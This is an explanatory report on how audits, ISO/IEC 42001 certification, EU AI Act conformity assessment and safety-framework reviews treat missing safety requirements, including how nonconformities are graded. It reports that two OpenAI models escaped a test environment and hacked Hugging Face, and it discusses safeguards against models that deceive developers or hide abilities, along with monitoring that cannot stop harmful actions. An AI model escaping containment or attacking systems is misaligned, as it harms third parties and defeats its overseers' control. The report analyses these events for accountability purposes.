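# How Audits and Conformity Assessments of AI Developers Treat Missing Safety Requirements

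## Who checks AI developers, and against what requirements

In an audit of an artificial intelligence (AI) developer, someone who did not do the work being checked systematically assesses whether the developer meets stated criteria. The criteria can come from an international standard, a law, or the developer's own rules. Accounting firms, certifiers, testing organisations and regulators all do some of this checking, on quite different terms.

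Third-party compliance reviews are needed because the staff who carry out a company's safety rules know far more about what happened than almost anyone else does (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025, *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*). Customers, governments and rival companies know less, and often so do the company's own directors and senior managers.

An omission is a required step, control or document that is absent, that nobody carried out, or that the developer cannot show anyone carried out. How an assessor responds to an omission depends heavily on the kind of check and on who set the requirement.

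### Terms

Conformity assessment is the broadest term. BSI, the British standards body, uses it for any process of demonstrating whether something meets specified requirements, including testing, inspection, certification and accreditation. The assessor can be the organisation responsible for the product (a first party), someone with an interest in using it, such as a customer (a second party), or an independent body (a third party). A company that checks its own product against a legal requirement has therefore carried out a conformity assessment, even without outside review.

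Certification is a third party's written confirmation that a product, process or system meets requirements. The certification bodies that matter most here audit management systems, which are the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to run some part of its work. These bodies issue the certificate and can suspend or withdraw it. Accreditation is a higher body's formal recognition that a certification body is competent and impartial. The accreditation body does not decide whether a particular developer passes.

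A notified body is an outside assessor that an EU member state designates to carry out conformity assessments required by EU product law. The name comes from the state's duty to notify the European Commission and the other member states of each designation. For AI, a designation covers only particular types of system, with separate codes for remote biometric identification, emotion recognition and generative AI, among others. A body designated to assess one type of system may therefore have no authority to assess another.

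The last two terms, compliance review and adequacy review, apply to safety frameworks, which are developers' published rules for testing their most capable models for severe risks and acting on the results. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of twelve companies that had published one by May 2025. A compliance review assesses whether a company follows its framework, while an adequacy review assesses whether the framework, and the way the company applies it, is good enough to contain the risk.

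Suppose a developer's framework requires only one weak test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. If the developer runs that test, it passes a compliance review but may still fail an adequacy review. A developer that has an excellent framework but skips a required test fails the compliance review. Omissions are mainly a matter for compliance reviews, because something has to be required before it can be missing. But the most dangerous gap may be a safeguard that no one wrote down, and a compliance review has no criterion for detecting it.

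Writers use "audit" and "review" inconsistently. Homewood and colleagues reserve "review" for checks against voluntary standards, often a company's own, and associate "audit" with legal obligations, more formal procedures and a higher level of assurance (how confident readers should be in the conclusion). Others also call voluntary checks audits, so the label alone does not reliably show how thorough a check was.

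### Four arrangements

Four arrangements account for most outside or formal checking of AI developers. The EU's has two routes, which the table lists separately.

| Arrangement | Source of the requirements | Assessor | Who pays | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certification of an AI management system | ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard | Certification body | Developer | Certificate |
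| EU AI Act, internal control | The Act's rules for high-risk systems | The provider itself | Provider | Provider's declaration of conformity |
| EU AI Act, notified body | The same rules | Notified body | Provider | Notified body's certificate, then the provider's declaration |
| Third-party review of a safety framework | The developer's own framework | Outside firm of the developer's choice | Developer | Report, with as much disclosure as the developer allows |
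| White House accord | The accord's commitments and each company's own controls | External auditor or evaluator | No funding rule; each company hires its own | Reports to an independent board committee |

Certification under ISO/IEC 42001 has the most established procedures. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006 (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2025), sets rules for the bodies that audit and certify AI management systems. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems, and adds requirements specific to AI. ISO's rationale is that auditors need specialised knowledge of matters such as data quality and transparency. Accreditation bodies use ISO/IEC 42006 to assess the certifiers. Certification covers how an organisation manages AI, so a certificate is evidence that a company has a working process for identifying and handling risks,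 but much weaker evidence that any one model is safe.

In a review of a safety framework, by contrast, almost everything is open to negotiation. By 2025, Anthropic and G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, had committed to commissioning such reviews. Homewood and colleagues consider many possible reviewers: the Big Four accounting firms, consultancies, law firms, security auditors, specialist AI auditors, and evaluation organisations such as METR and Apollo Research, which test what models can do. Their minimal version of the review uses only a Big Four firm, while more demanding versions add an evaluation firm or experts in the relevant risks. The reviewer may apply the framework as written or first break it down into separate controls.

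The company pays for the reviewer and for the time of its managers, lawyers and interviewed staff. Some of that cost is the same however narrow the review, so smaller developers might be unable to afford one. Disclosure of the result can range from nothing to a detailed public report with follow-up actions. Under the minimal approach that Homewood and colleagues describe, the public learns only that a review took place. Outsiders then learn very little about omissions, because the announcement would be the same whether the review found ten or none.

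### The AI Act's two routes, and when they apply

The EU AI Act places its most detailed product requirements on "high-risk" systems. Examples on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include software that sorts job applicants' CVs, scores exams or decides access to credit, and AI used in robot-assisted surgery. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. Annex I lists existing product laws, such as those on medical devices, toys and lifts. An AI system can be high-risk if it is a product covered by one of those laws or a safety component of one.

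Under internal control, the provider (broadly, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name) checks its own quality management system and the system's technical documentation against the Act, then signs an EU declaration of conformity. Under the other route, a notified body examines the quality management system and the documentation and issues a certificate if they pass.

Notified bodies have a limited role in these checks. Among the Annex III uses, only biometric systems can currently involve one, as the recitals to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) confirm. Even a provider of biometric systems may choose internal control if it has fully applied the relevant harmonised standards, which are European technical standards written to support the law. A recruitment tool or a credit scorer will reach the market on its provider's own declaration.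 Annex I products follow the procedure in their own sector's law, which may require a notified body, but the 2026 amendments clarify that adding an AI safety component does not by itself oblige a manufacturer to use one.

A special rule applies to companies that build high-risk systems on their own general-purpose models. If such a system needs third-party assessment, the Commission's AI Office is generally responsible for it. The Commission entrusts the work to a notified body, which acts on the Commission's behalf, and the provider pays that body directly.

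The European Parliament and Council postponed the high-risk duties because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready. The duties will apply to Annex III systems from **2 December 2027** instead of 2 August 2026, and to Annex I systems from **2 August 2028** instead of 2 August 2027. The standards matter to providers because, as Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains, the law presumes that a provider who follows a standard meets the duties it covers. This presumption of conformity applies once the standard's reference appears in the EU's Official Journal.

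Providers should not count on another delay if the standards are late again. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) stresses that legislators chose fixed dates that do not depend on when the standards are published. Systems already on the market before the relevant date come under the high-risk rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. As of December 2026, no provider has to have completed a high-risk conformity assessment under the Act, and providers have until the deadline to fix any gaps in their assessment files.

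This procedure also does not cover the underlying models themselves. Providers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and AI agents, have had separate duties since 2 August 2025. They must keep technical documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. The Commission has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026. Providers can rely on an approved code of practice to show that they comply, but signing up to a code does not give them the presumption of conformity that following a harmonised standard does.

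### The White House accord

In the United States the newest arrangement is a promise. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, in whose place later government statements list SpaceX. Infosecurity Magazine describes the four layers of controls that the companies accepted:

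1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into or use technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
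3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the people who run the controls and from both sets of auditors, and ensures that the company deals with what they find.

The original text had no timetable. The White House published one after a meeting on 3 December 2026 between the companies and the administration's AI task force. According to Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and an independent board committee is to meet to review compliance. The commitment to that meeting is weaker than the others.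 The companies only "will aim to" hold it, according to the White House statement quoted from a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

Stan observes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract, before anyone has examined any of its controls.

The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding, but National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* finds no penalties, no federal agency to supervise compliance and no government certification. The signatories did agree to meet regularly to develop standards, and they left open the possibility that some of the measures might become law. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, notes that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing methodology. Desai (2026), whose firm sells accredited AI assurance and stands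 to gain from stricter rules, correctly points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an assessor or what independence requires.

The evaluators that AI developers have turned to, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, are small and mostly non-profit. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported in October that nobody had yet settled how these evaluators should be funded, how much access they would get or whom they would report to.

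The missing method is a serious weakness when it comes to omissions. The auditor judges whether controls operate as intended, but the company itself decides most of the details of what is intended. If a company had no monitoring at all for biological threats, the auditor could object under the accord itself. If the company had some monitoring but had never adopted a particular test that other developers consider essential, the auditor would have little basis to object unless the minimum standards due in January include that test.

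### What an omission leaves to decide

An assessor might find no result for a biological-weapons test in the files for a developer's latest model, even though the developer's safety framework calls for that test before every release.

A missing test report may mean that the developer ran the test and misfiled the report, or that it released the model without knowing whether it was dangerous. Because the developer holds most of the evidence, the outcome can depend on whether the assessor has to show that the test never took place or the developer has to show that it did. If the assessment finds that the test was not run, the developer might only have to run it now, or it might also have to change the process that allowed the release, give up a certificate, or withdraw the model until the result is in.

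## Turning obligations into checks and finding what is missing

An assessor can find an omission only by comparing what a developer did with a list of what it should have done. Certification rules require an auditor who records a nonconformity, meaning a failure to fulfil a requirement, to cite the specific requirement and set out the evidence. This rule comes from ISO/IEC 17021-1, and NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report*, the form India's accreditation board uses to check certifiers, reproduces it.

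Safety frameworks are harder to use as a checklist than standards are because they mix firm promises with hopes and general description. Someone has to decide which sentences are commitments and what would count as keeping them.

A fictional developer's safety framework requires the final version of every model to undergo a biological-misuse evaluation before release. This evaluation tests whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. The developer ran it on a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training, and the result fell below the level at which the framework requires extra safeguards. The developer then continued training for some weeks and released the model without repeating the evaluation.

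Real developers also rely on tests of earlier versions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company's account of its safety testing of a coding model, reports that two outside organisations, Irregular and Apollo Research, tested a "near-final, representative version". Red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, spent 3,526 hours testing one of the model's safeguards, but with earlier models running behind it. OpenAI says newer versions could change some of the results, though probably not by much. Testing earlier versions is an omission only if a requirement specifies which version the testers must use.

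### Three ways to make a commitment checkable

Homewood and colleagues set out three options. The reviewer can grade the framework's commitments as written, the company can first translate them into controls, or the company can first translate them into processes with maturity levels.

Grading the commitments as written takes the least work. Outsiders can follow the results because each grade corresponds to a sentence they can read. The grade may be a pass or a fail, a degree of compliance or, less commonly, a statement of how confident the reviewer is that the company complied. This method works well when the commitment is precise. The fictional developer's framework specifies the final model, so the checkpoint test plainly fails. If the framework had committed the developer only to "evaluate models for biological misuse", the same test might have passed.

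Many real commitments are closer to the vague version. Homewood and colleagues quote a 2025 Anthropic framework under which the company "may also solicit external expert input" before its final decisions. No company can breach this wording, because it permits an action without requiring it. Homewood and colleagues recommend if-then commitments, which state the condition that triggers an action. If the wording stays vague, the reviewer may have to report that they cannot determine compliance.

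The second option is a control framework. A control is a policy, process or technical measure that modifies a risk. For each commitment, the company or a firm it hires writes down an objective, meaning an outcome that must hold, and then identifies or designs controls to support it. The controls have to be in place before the review starts. Homewood and colleagues illustrate this with a mock objective, that a model's safety case stays accurate after deployment. (A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use.) Five controls support it, and the reviewer marks each one yes or no:

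- Two team members are responsible for monitoring the safety case.
- The on-call engineer has a protocol for escalating incidents.
- Product managers have a system for sorting user feedback.
- Staff review the threat model every quarter.
- Staff hold a check-in meeting about the safety case after each release.

A reviewer can check whether a quarterly review took place far more easily than whether a safety case is "accurate". But all five answers could be yes even if the safety case is wrong, because none of the controls requires anyone to retest the model. If an update made the model much better at biology, the two monitors could hold their meeting, see no incident reports and leave the safety case unchanged. A reviewer who works only from the list of controls would miss this gap, because it arose when the objective was translated into controls. Since the company normally produces that list,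 a reviewer should compare it with the framework before testing anything.

Reviewers test only a random selection of the controls for each objective. If an objective has five controls and one is absent, a reviewer who tests three has a 40% chance of not finding the gap.

The third option is a process maturity framework, in which the company lists the processes its commitments depend on and describes each at successive levels of quality. Homewood and colleagues use five levels, from "reactive" to "optimized", and apply them to a commitment to forecast when models will reach dangerous capabilities. At the lowest level, the company does little or no forecasting. At the second, it repeats its forecasts regularly, such as every quarter. At the third, "defined & managed", it forecasts consistently with a fully described method and uses the results in its decisions. Companies often set the third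 level as their target, and a company that reaches its target counts as compliant.

Maturity levels can reveal a weakness that a yes/no list would miss, such as an evaluation that staff run differently each time, but they are poorly suited to a single lapse. The fictional developer skipped the test on the model that the public is now using, yet its process might still deserve the third level if it tested the final version of every previous model by a documented method and sent the results to senior managers. A strict reviewer could reply that one lapse shows the process isn't consistent, but the fact that nobody tested the released model matters more than which grade the process deserves.

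A control is the better choice for a requirement attached to one model and one date. A control such as "A report on the biological-misuse evaluation of the release version, dated before release" leaves little to argue about. However, controls are somewhat rigid, because the company may have to rewrite them whenever the risks or its testing methods change.

### Four kinds of omission

Something can be missing for four different reasons, and a compliance review on its own reliably reveals only some of them.

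| Kind of omission | How it would look in the fictional case | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Never in the criteria | The framework does not mention biological misuse, or does not say which version to test | An adequacy review, or a comparison with other frameworks |
| Excluded from scope | The framework requires the evaluation, but the developer exempts updates to existing models | A check of the scope and of the reasons for the exemption |
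| Adopted but not carried out | The developer tested only the checkpoint | A compliance review |
| Carried out but not recorded | Staff tested the final model but kept no report | A compliance review, followed by interviews or a search of system logs |

The fictional developer adopted the requirement but did not carry it out. A reviewer with only the files could not distinguish this from a test that was run but not recorded. The developer has failed to show compliance in either case, but poor record-keeping requires a different fix from skipped tests.

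A requirement that was never in the criteria is an omission only in a loose sense, but some evidence indicates how common such gaps are.

### What frameworks leave out

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks that twelve companies had published by December 2025. All but three (Cohere, NVIDIA and xAI) specified when or how often the company would evaluate its models. Only seven included a commitment on capability elicitation, which means testing a model in a way that does not underestimate what it can do. Nine set out conditions for halting deployment, and eight for halting development.

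Where a framework had no rule on timing or elicitation, a compliance review would have had no requirement to check on that point. METR counted whether an element was present at all, so fewer frameworks probably had a rule precise enough to check. Companies have revised their frameworks since then.

SaferAI, a French nonprofit, has tried to measure the quality of safety practices as well as their presence. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) describes SaferAI's July 2025 rating, which scored published frameworks on 65 criteria. A score of 0% on a criterion means that the framework does not mention it, and 100% means exemplary implementation. The criteria include whether outsiders test the company's models and whether the company discloses how often it evaluates them. SaferAI judged that no company, including Anthropic, was close to having strong risk management.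 Google DeepMind had scored twice as high as Meta in the previous round in October 2024, but Meta was ahead by July 2025.

A company's overall score does not distinguish subjects that its framework omits from subjects that it covers badly, so finding omissions requires the scores on individual criteria, where a zero marks a gap. Google DeepMind objected that the rating did not take account of all its safety work. That objection is reasonable for a measure of safety, but it matters less for finding omissions, because a company can stop an unwritten practice at any time without breaching its framework.

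California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The statute lists subjects that the framework must address, such as how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but the company chooses most of the substance. This gives developers an incentive to make vague commitments, because a company that promises to test every final model can break the law by skipping one, and it faces much less legal risk if it promises only to "assess" its models.

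### Leaving a control out on purpose

ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, has a formal procedure for excluding controls. Sigman (2025), in *ISO 42001*, counts 38 controls under nine objectives in the standard's Annex A. An organisation assesses its risks, decides which controls it needs and lists them in a statement of applicability, with reasons for each inclusion and exclusion. A company that buys all its AI from suppliers might reasonably exclude a control on how it collects training data. If it records a sound reason, the missing control is not a nonconformity.

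ISO/IEC 42006, the companion standard for certifiers, makes the certifier responsible for checking a client's reasons for leaving out a requirement. Without this check, clients could easily avoid inconvenient requirements. According to the clauses that NABCB reproduces, the certifier must ensure that the scope of certification covers all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system, and that the statement of applicability reflects them. It must also ensure that the client has identified the necessary controls based on its risk assessment.

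The client's risk assessment must also cover connections across the boundary of its scope, including computer systems it shares with another organisation and functions it outsources. The fictional developer could not exclude biological evaluations from its audit simply by hiring a contractor to run them.

The risk assessment is the weak point because everything else depends on it. If the developer never listed biological misuse as a risk, its statement of applicability could be consistent with its risk assessment even though both omit that risk. A certifier has grounds to object, because it must confirm that the risk assessment adequately reflects the client's activities, but it needs auditors who know enough about advanced models to notice that a risk is missing.

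Certification can also cover more than Annex A. The audit criteria include the client's own processes and documentation, and the main audit, called stage 2, is partly meant to confirm that the client follows its own policies and procedures. If the fictional developer had made its safety framework part of its management system, the skipped evaluation would be a nonconformity, and the auditor would have to grade it as major or minor. If the developer had kept the framework separate, a certification audit might never examine the skipped evaluation.

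A certificate is weak evidence about any one model, partly because of the audit's length and methods. Sigman puts stage 1 at one or two days and stage 2 at one to three weeks. Stage 1 mainly covers design and documentation. In stage 2, auditors interview staff and examine how the processes work, but their job does not include running safety evaluations on the client's models. In each of the two years after certification, a shorter surveillance audit covers only a sample of the Annex A controls. A developer could release several models between audits.

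The rules on certificates reflect this limit. Every ISO/IEC 42001 certificate must carry a notice that the certificate does not authorise labelling products, processes or services. A client may not put the certifier's mark on a product or imply that the certifier has approved one.

The certificate must also identify the version of the statement of applicability it is based on. A customer who wants to know what the developer left out should ask for that version. The certifier normally needs the developer's consent to share it, because it must keep information about the developer confidential unless the developer has made it public. The public may therefore see the certificate but not the exclusions.

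All these checks depend on the certifier following ISO/IEC 42006, and an outside body verifies this through accreditation. Sigman, whose employer Schellman sells accredited certification, recalls that one organisation announced the first ISO/IEC 42001 certification before the final draft of the standard was out, so its auditors could not have checked it against the finished list of requirements.

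### A dispute over whether a requirement existed

When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, the company and its critics largely agreed about what it had done but disagreed about whether it had to do more.

OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that this classification required safeguards against misalignment, which protect against a model that deceives its developers, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The group said OpenAI appeared to have released the model without these safeguards. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the group argued OpenAI had therefore also broken California's SB 53.

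OpenAI replied that the requirement did not apply. In the system card, it called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and conceded that readers could take it to require the safeguards for any internal use of a model with High cyber capability. OpenAI wrote that it meant to require them only when such capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability.

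The case probably depends on the question of wording. OpenAI was monitoring its internal use of the model, but only asynchronously, so the monitoring could not stop a harmful action as it happened. OpenAI acknowledges in the system card that this monitoring would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards against internal deployment risks. If the requirement applied, OpenAI would have struggled to show that it had complied.

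Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, found no ambiguity in the documents. The Midas Project argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. This argument is stronger because it holds even if OpenAI is right about what it originally meant. A reviewer has to apply the framework as it stood on the release date, because a framework hardly constrains a developer that can settle ambiguities in its own favour in the document accompanying the release.

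OpenAI's position also has an internal problem. The company admitted that it had no robust test or threshold for long-range autonomy, and it relied instead on proxy tests and the judgement of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. Some evidence in the system card counts against OpenAI's position. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, saw the model make new findings after tens of hours of cybersecurity work. OpenAI itself wrote that the model's performance in simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".

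OpenAI treated the model as High for cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out, but it treated long-range autonomy as absent because it had no evidence that the model possessed it. If OpenAI had been as cautious about autonomy as it was about cybersecurity, even its own reading of the framework would have required the safeguards.

A control written in advance could have prevented much of this argument by specifying the test for long-range autonomy, the score that triggers the safeguards, and what to do if no adequate test exists. Without one, it was unclear who could settle the dispute. The California attorney general's office, which enforces SB 53, would neither confirm nor deny to Nolan that it was investigating.

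The dispute returned in July, after two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased system, broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The models reportedly worked on their own for days. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, quotes the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, asking where the safeguards were now that a model clearly had long-range autonomy. The incident makes OpenAI's reason for omitting the safeguards very hard to defend for these newer models, though it does not settle what GPT-5.3-Codex could do in February.

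Several experts also thought that the hack put the models at the Critical level, at which the framework commits OpenAI to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The wording again left room for doubt, because the definition refers to finding previously unknown security flaws "of all severity levels". Johnston thought that the models qualified on a plain reading, but accepted that the flaws in this attack might not have been severe enough.

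Another complaint, in September, concerned much clearer wording. In May, OpenAI had published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with SB 53. It requires the company to assess every new model in four risk categories and assign a tier from one to three in each. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no such tiers in the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. According to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework does not assess one of the four categories, loss of control.

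OpenAI said it was confident it complied with the law. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices align with regulation. That is a weak answer if, as Forlini reports, the newer document is the framework that SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow. Outsiders still can't tell whether OpenAI failed to assign the tiers or assigned them internally without publishing them.

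In November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the grounds are public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices, neither of which depends on how a court would read the Preparedness Framework.

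## Grading an omission as major or minor

A certification auditor who confirms an omission records it as a nonconformity and grades it major or minor. The grade determines how much the developer must do before it is certified. For a major nonconformity, the certification body must verify both the correction, which repairs the omission, and the corrective action, which removes its cause. For a minor one, it need only review and accept the developer's plan. A developer can therefore receive an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate while a known minor omission is still unrepaired.

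Suppose the fictional developer, which skipped the biological-misuse evaluation on its final model, has made its safety framework part of its certified management system. The auditor then has a requirement to cite.

### Recording the finding

The clauses of ISO/IEC 17021-1 that NABCB reproduces require the auditor to cite the requirement, state the failure clearly, and cite the evidence. Here the requirement is the framework's sentence about final versions. The statement could be "The developer released the model without running the biological-misuse evaluation on the final version." The evidence would include the evaluation report identifying the checkpoint, the training logs showing the later training, and the release record.

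Precise wording matters because the people who decide on the certificate must be different from those who carried out the audit, so they depend heavily on what the auditors wrote. The Global Harmonization Task Force, a group of medical device regulators and industry representatives, gives an example of bad wording in *Nonconformity Grading System for Regulatory Purposes and Information Exchange* (2012): "There was no evidence of training to the medical devices directive". The better version identifies the manufacturer's own training procedure by number and states that the manufacturer did not follow it for its internal auditors.

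The auditor must not suggest the cause of a nonconformity or its solution. An auditor who suspects that staff skipped the evaluation to meet a launch date must leave that suspicion out, and the developer must analyse the cause itself. This rule keeps auditors from assessing their own advice at the next visit, though it also means the developer gets no advice from an auditor who may understand the problem better.

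Auditors may also record "opportunities for improvement", which are suggestions the client can ignore, but they are not allowed to record a nonconformity as one. Without this rule, a certifier that wanted to keep a paying client happy could turn any awkward finding into a suggestion.

Some certifiers use further categories. In *Question 39.1 Findings classification* (2020), European Accreditation (EA), the association of Europe's national accreditation bodies, considered a certifier's plan to grade findings as major, minor, observation or opportunity for improvement. An observation was a finding that could lead to a nonconformity. EA accepted the extra label provided auditors could clearly tell observations from opportunities for improvement. It objected to the certifier's definition of a major nonconformity, which referred to a "crucial impact" on objectives without making clear that the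 client had to have failed a requirement. The auditor must establish that failure before grading it.

An auditor cannot grade the skipped evaluation as an observation, because the developer has already broken the requirement. An observation might be appropriate if the developer had tested the final model but only one employee knew how to run the test.

The developer can dispute the finding, in which case the audit team leader must try to resolve the disagreement and record whatever remains unresolved. EA (2014) explained in a collection of answers to certifiers' questions that the client must acknowledge that it understands a nonconformity and agree on a timescale for responding, but does not have to accept that the auditor is right.

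### The current definitions

The edition of ISO/IEC 17021-1 that ISO (2015) published is still current. Under it, a nonconformity is major if it "affects the capability of the management system to achieve the intended results". It is minor if it does not. A note to the definition adds two circumstances in which an auditor could grade a finding as major:

- The auditor has significant doubt about whether the client controls its processes effectively, or about whether its products or services will do what is required of them.
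- Several minor nonconformities concern the same requirement or issue and could demonstrate a systemic failure.

The note helps because auditors often cannot directly observe whether an omission affects results. They can grade it as major if they have significant doubt about one of the matters the note lists.

Suppose an auditor looks at three earlier releases by the fictional developer. One evaluation report has no approval signature, another does not identify the model version, and staff filed the third a month late. Each lapse might be minor if staff clearly ran the right test on time. Together they suggest that nobody controls the evaluation records, so the auditor could reasonably combine them into a major nonconformity.

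The skipped evaluation is harder to grade. The developer could argue that this was one lapse in a process that had worked for every previous model, and that the checkpoint's result was below the level that requires extra safeguards. On that view, the system can still achieve its intended results, so the finding is minor.

However, the developer would need to do more than point to the checkpoint, because weeks of further training can change what a model can do.

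The auditor should also find out whether the release procedure contained any check for a report on the final version. If it did not, there is significant doubt about process control. If it did and a manager overrode it, the doubt about the process is narrower, but the developer still released the model without a test that it had itself specified. The auditor should grade the finding as major in both cases, and can do so without knowing what the missing test would have shown.

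The grade also depends on the intended results, which EA notes can differ even between organisations of almost the same size in the same sector. If a developer's stated aim is to release no model before establishing whether it could help someone make a biological weapon, skipping that evaluation directly defeats the aim. If the stated aim is "responsible innovation", the developer can more easily argue that the omission is minor. Vague objectives can therefore lower a grade from major to minor, just as vague commitments can prevent a finding.

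Neither the definitions nor the note mentions intent. HKAS's *Nonconformities and their grading* (2022), which Hong Kong's accreditation service applies to the laboratories, certifiers and inspection bodies it accredits, does not allow a deliberate violation of the service's regulations to be graded minor. A minor nonconformity that persists for a long time without a plausible explanation may count as deliberate. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a deliberate decision to skip the evaluation would matter mainly as evidence that the developer's managers can bypass its controls.

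### Should every unmet requirement be major?

The test was different before 2015. Under the older clause, which EA quotes, a certifier had to verify the repair before certification if a nonconformity was a failure to fulfil one or more requirements of the management system standard, or if a situation raised significant doubt about the system's ability to achieve its intended outputs. For "any other nonconformities", an accepted plan was enough. EA's certification committee applied the labels "major" and "minor" to this clause, although the clause did not use those words.

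Read literally, the older clause made any breach of the standard itself a major finding, so a minor finding had to concern something else, such as the client's own procedures. An auditor who cited only the developer's framework might have been able to grade the skipped evaluation as minor, although the "significant doubt" test would probably still have made it major.

European Accreditation's *Question 35.10 Definition of nonconformity* contains a March 2018 objection to the change. RvA, the Dutch accreditation body, had been checking a certifier's file on a client seeking certification under ISO 9001, the general quality management standard. The client's management review did not demonstrably cover two topics the standard requires: opportunities for improvement, and whether the client's actions on risks and opportunities had worked. The certifier graded this as minor because the client's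 quality assurance department could show that it had managed both topics. The client added them to its review template and planned to use it the following year. The certifier then closed the finding and issued the certificate.

RvA accepted that the certifier had followed the 2015 definitions exactly, but thought the definitions were at fault. The certifier had issued a statement of conformity based on an audit that demonstrated a failure to conform. RvA argued that failure to fulfil a requirement of the standard should be major even if its effect on the intended results is unclear or cannot be demonstrated. The certifier would then have to confirm that the correction worked before closing the finding. RvA's other examples included a client that had not defined the criteria and scope of each internal audit.

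EA did not adopt this proposal or rule on whether the certifier had graded the management review correctly. It replied that the standard's writers intended two types of nonconformity, one of which a certifier can close conditionally, and that the grade depends on the nature, context and content of the finding. EA's 2014 collection describes its answers, including this one, as informational and warns against using them as official guidance.

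RvA has a good point that a customer who sees a certificate will probably assume the holder meets every requirement, and has no way of knowing that the certifier accepted a plan in place of a repair. However, this problem predates 2015. EA's committee had already confirmed under the older clause that a certifier could grant a certificate before minor nonconformities were corrected, provided the delay was short.

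RvA's own example also shows why its rule would be too broad. The client had dealt with both topics, but in the wrong forum. Grading that finding as major would treat the client the same as a company that never considers its risks. Auditors who did not want to delay a certificate over a template might record fewer nonconformities, which would leave customers worse off.

The argument is much stronger when the omission itself is the reason its effect is unknown. The fictional developer's evaluation was meant to find out whether the released model was dangerous. If the auditor needs proof of an effect before grading the finding as major, the developer benefits from not having run the test that could supply the proof. Under the 2015 definitions, a major nonconformity affects the system's capability and a minor one does not, which leaves unknown effects uncovered. An auditor can close most of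 this gap by treating a missing safety test, unlike a missing template heading, as raising significant doubt that the product meets its requirements.

Certifiers' definitions can be stricter than the standard's. LRQA's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Audit process*, a certifier's guide for clients, classes the absence of a management system element, or a failure to implement and maintain one, as major regardless of its effect. This is close to RvA's position but hard to reconcile with EA's view that certifiers' definitions must have the same meaning as the standard's. In practice the difference may be small, because a system missing an entire element will rarely achieve its intended results.

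LRQA's definition of a major finding also includes significant doubt about whether a client will achieve its "public commitments". A published safety framework is a public commitment, so an auditor using this definition would have strong grounds to grade the skipped evaluation as major.

Certifiers could meet part of RvA's objection by disclosing open findings. European Accreditation's *Question 48.17 ISO/IEC 17065* (2024) reports that an EA task group had suggested similar disclosure for product, process and service certification, which follows a separate standard. If a scheme lets clients fulfil some supporting requirements after certification, the group suggested, the certificate should state clearly which ones they had and had not fulfilled at the time of the decision. If ISO/IEC 42001 certificates did this, a customer could see that an evaluation was missing and decide whether to wait.

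### Adding up a grade

Medical device regulators found two grades too coarse for exchanging audit results between countries. The scheme GHTF published in 2012 replaces them with a grade from 1 to 5, which an auditor calculates in two steps.

The base grade depends on which clause of ISO 13485, the quality management standard for medical devices, the manufacturer failed to meet. A failure is graded 1 if the clause indirectly affects safety and performance, as those on documentation and management review do. It is graded 3 if the clause directly affects them, as those on design and production do. The auditor adds 1 if either of the previous two audits of the same sub-clause also found a nonconformity.

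The auditor then adds 1 if a documented process or procedure is absent and another 1 if the manufacturer released a nonconforming device. The maximum total is 6, but the auditor records it as 5 because a 5 already represents enough risk to require intervention.

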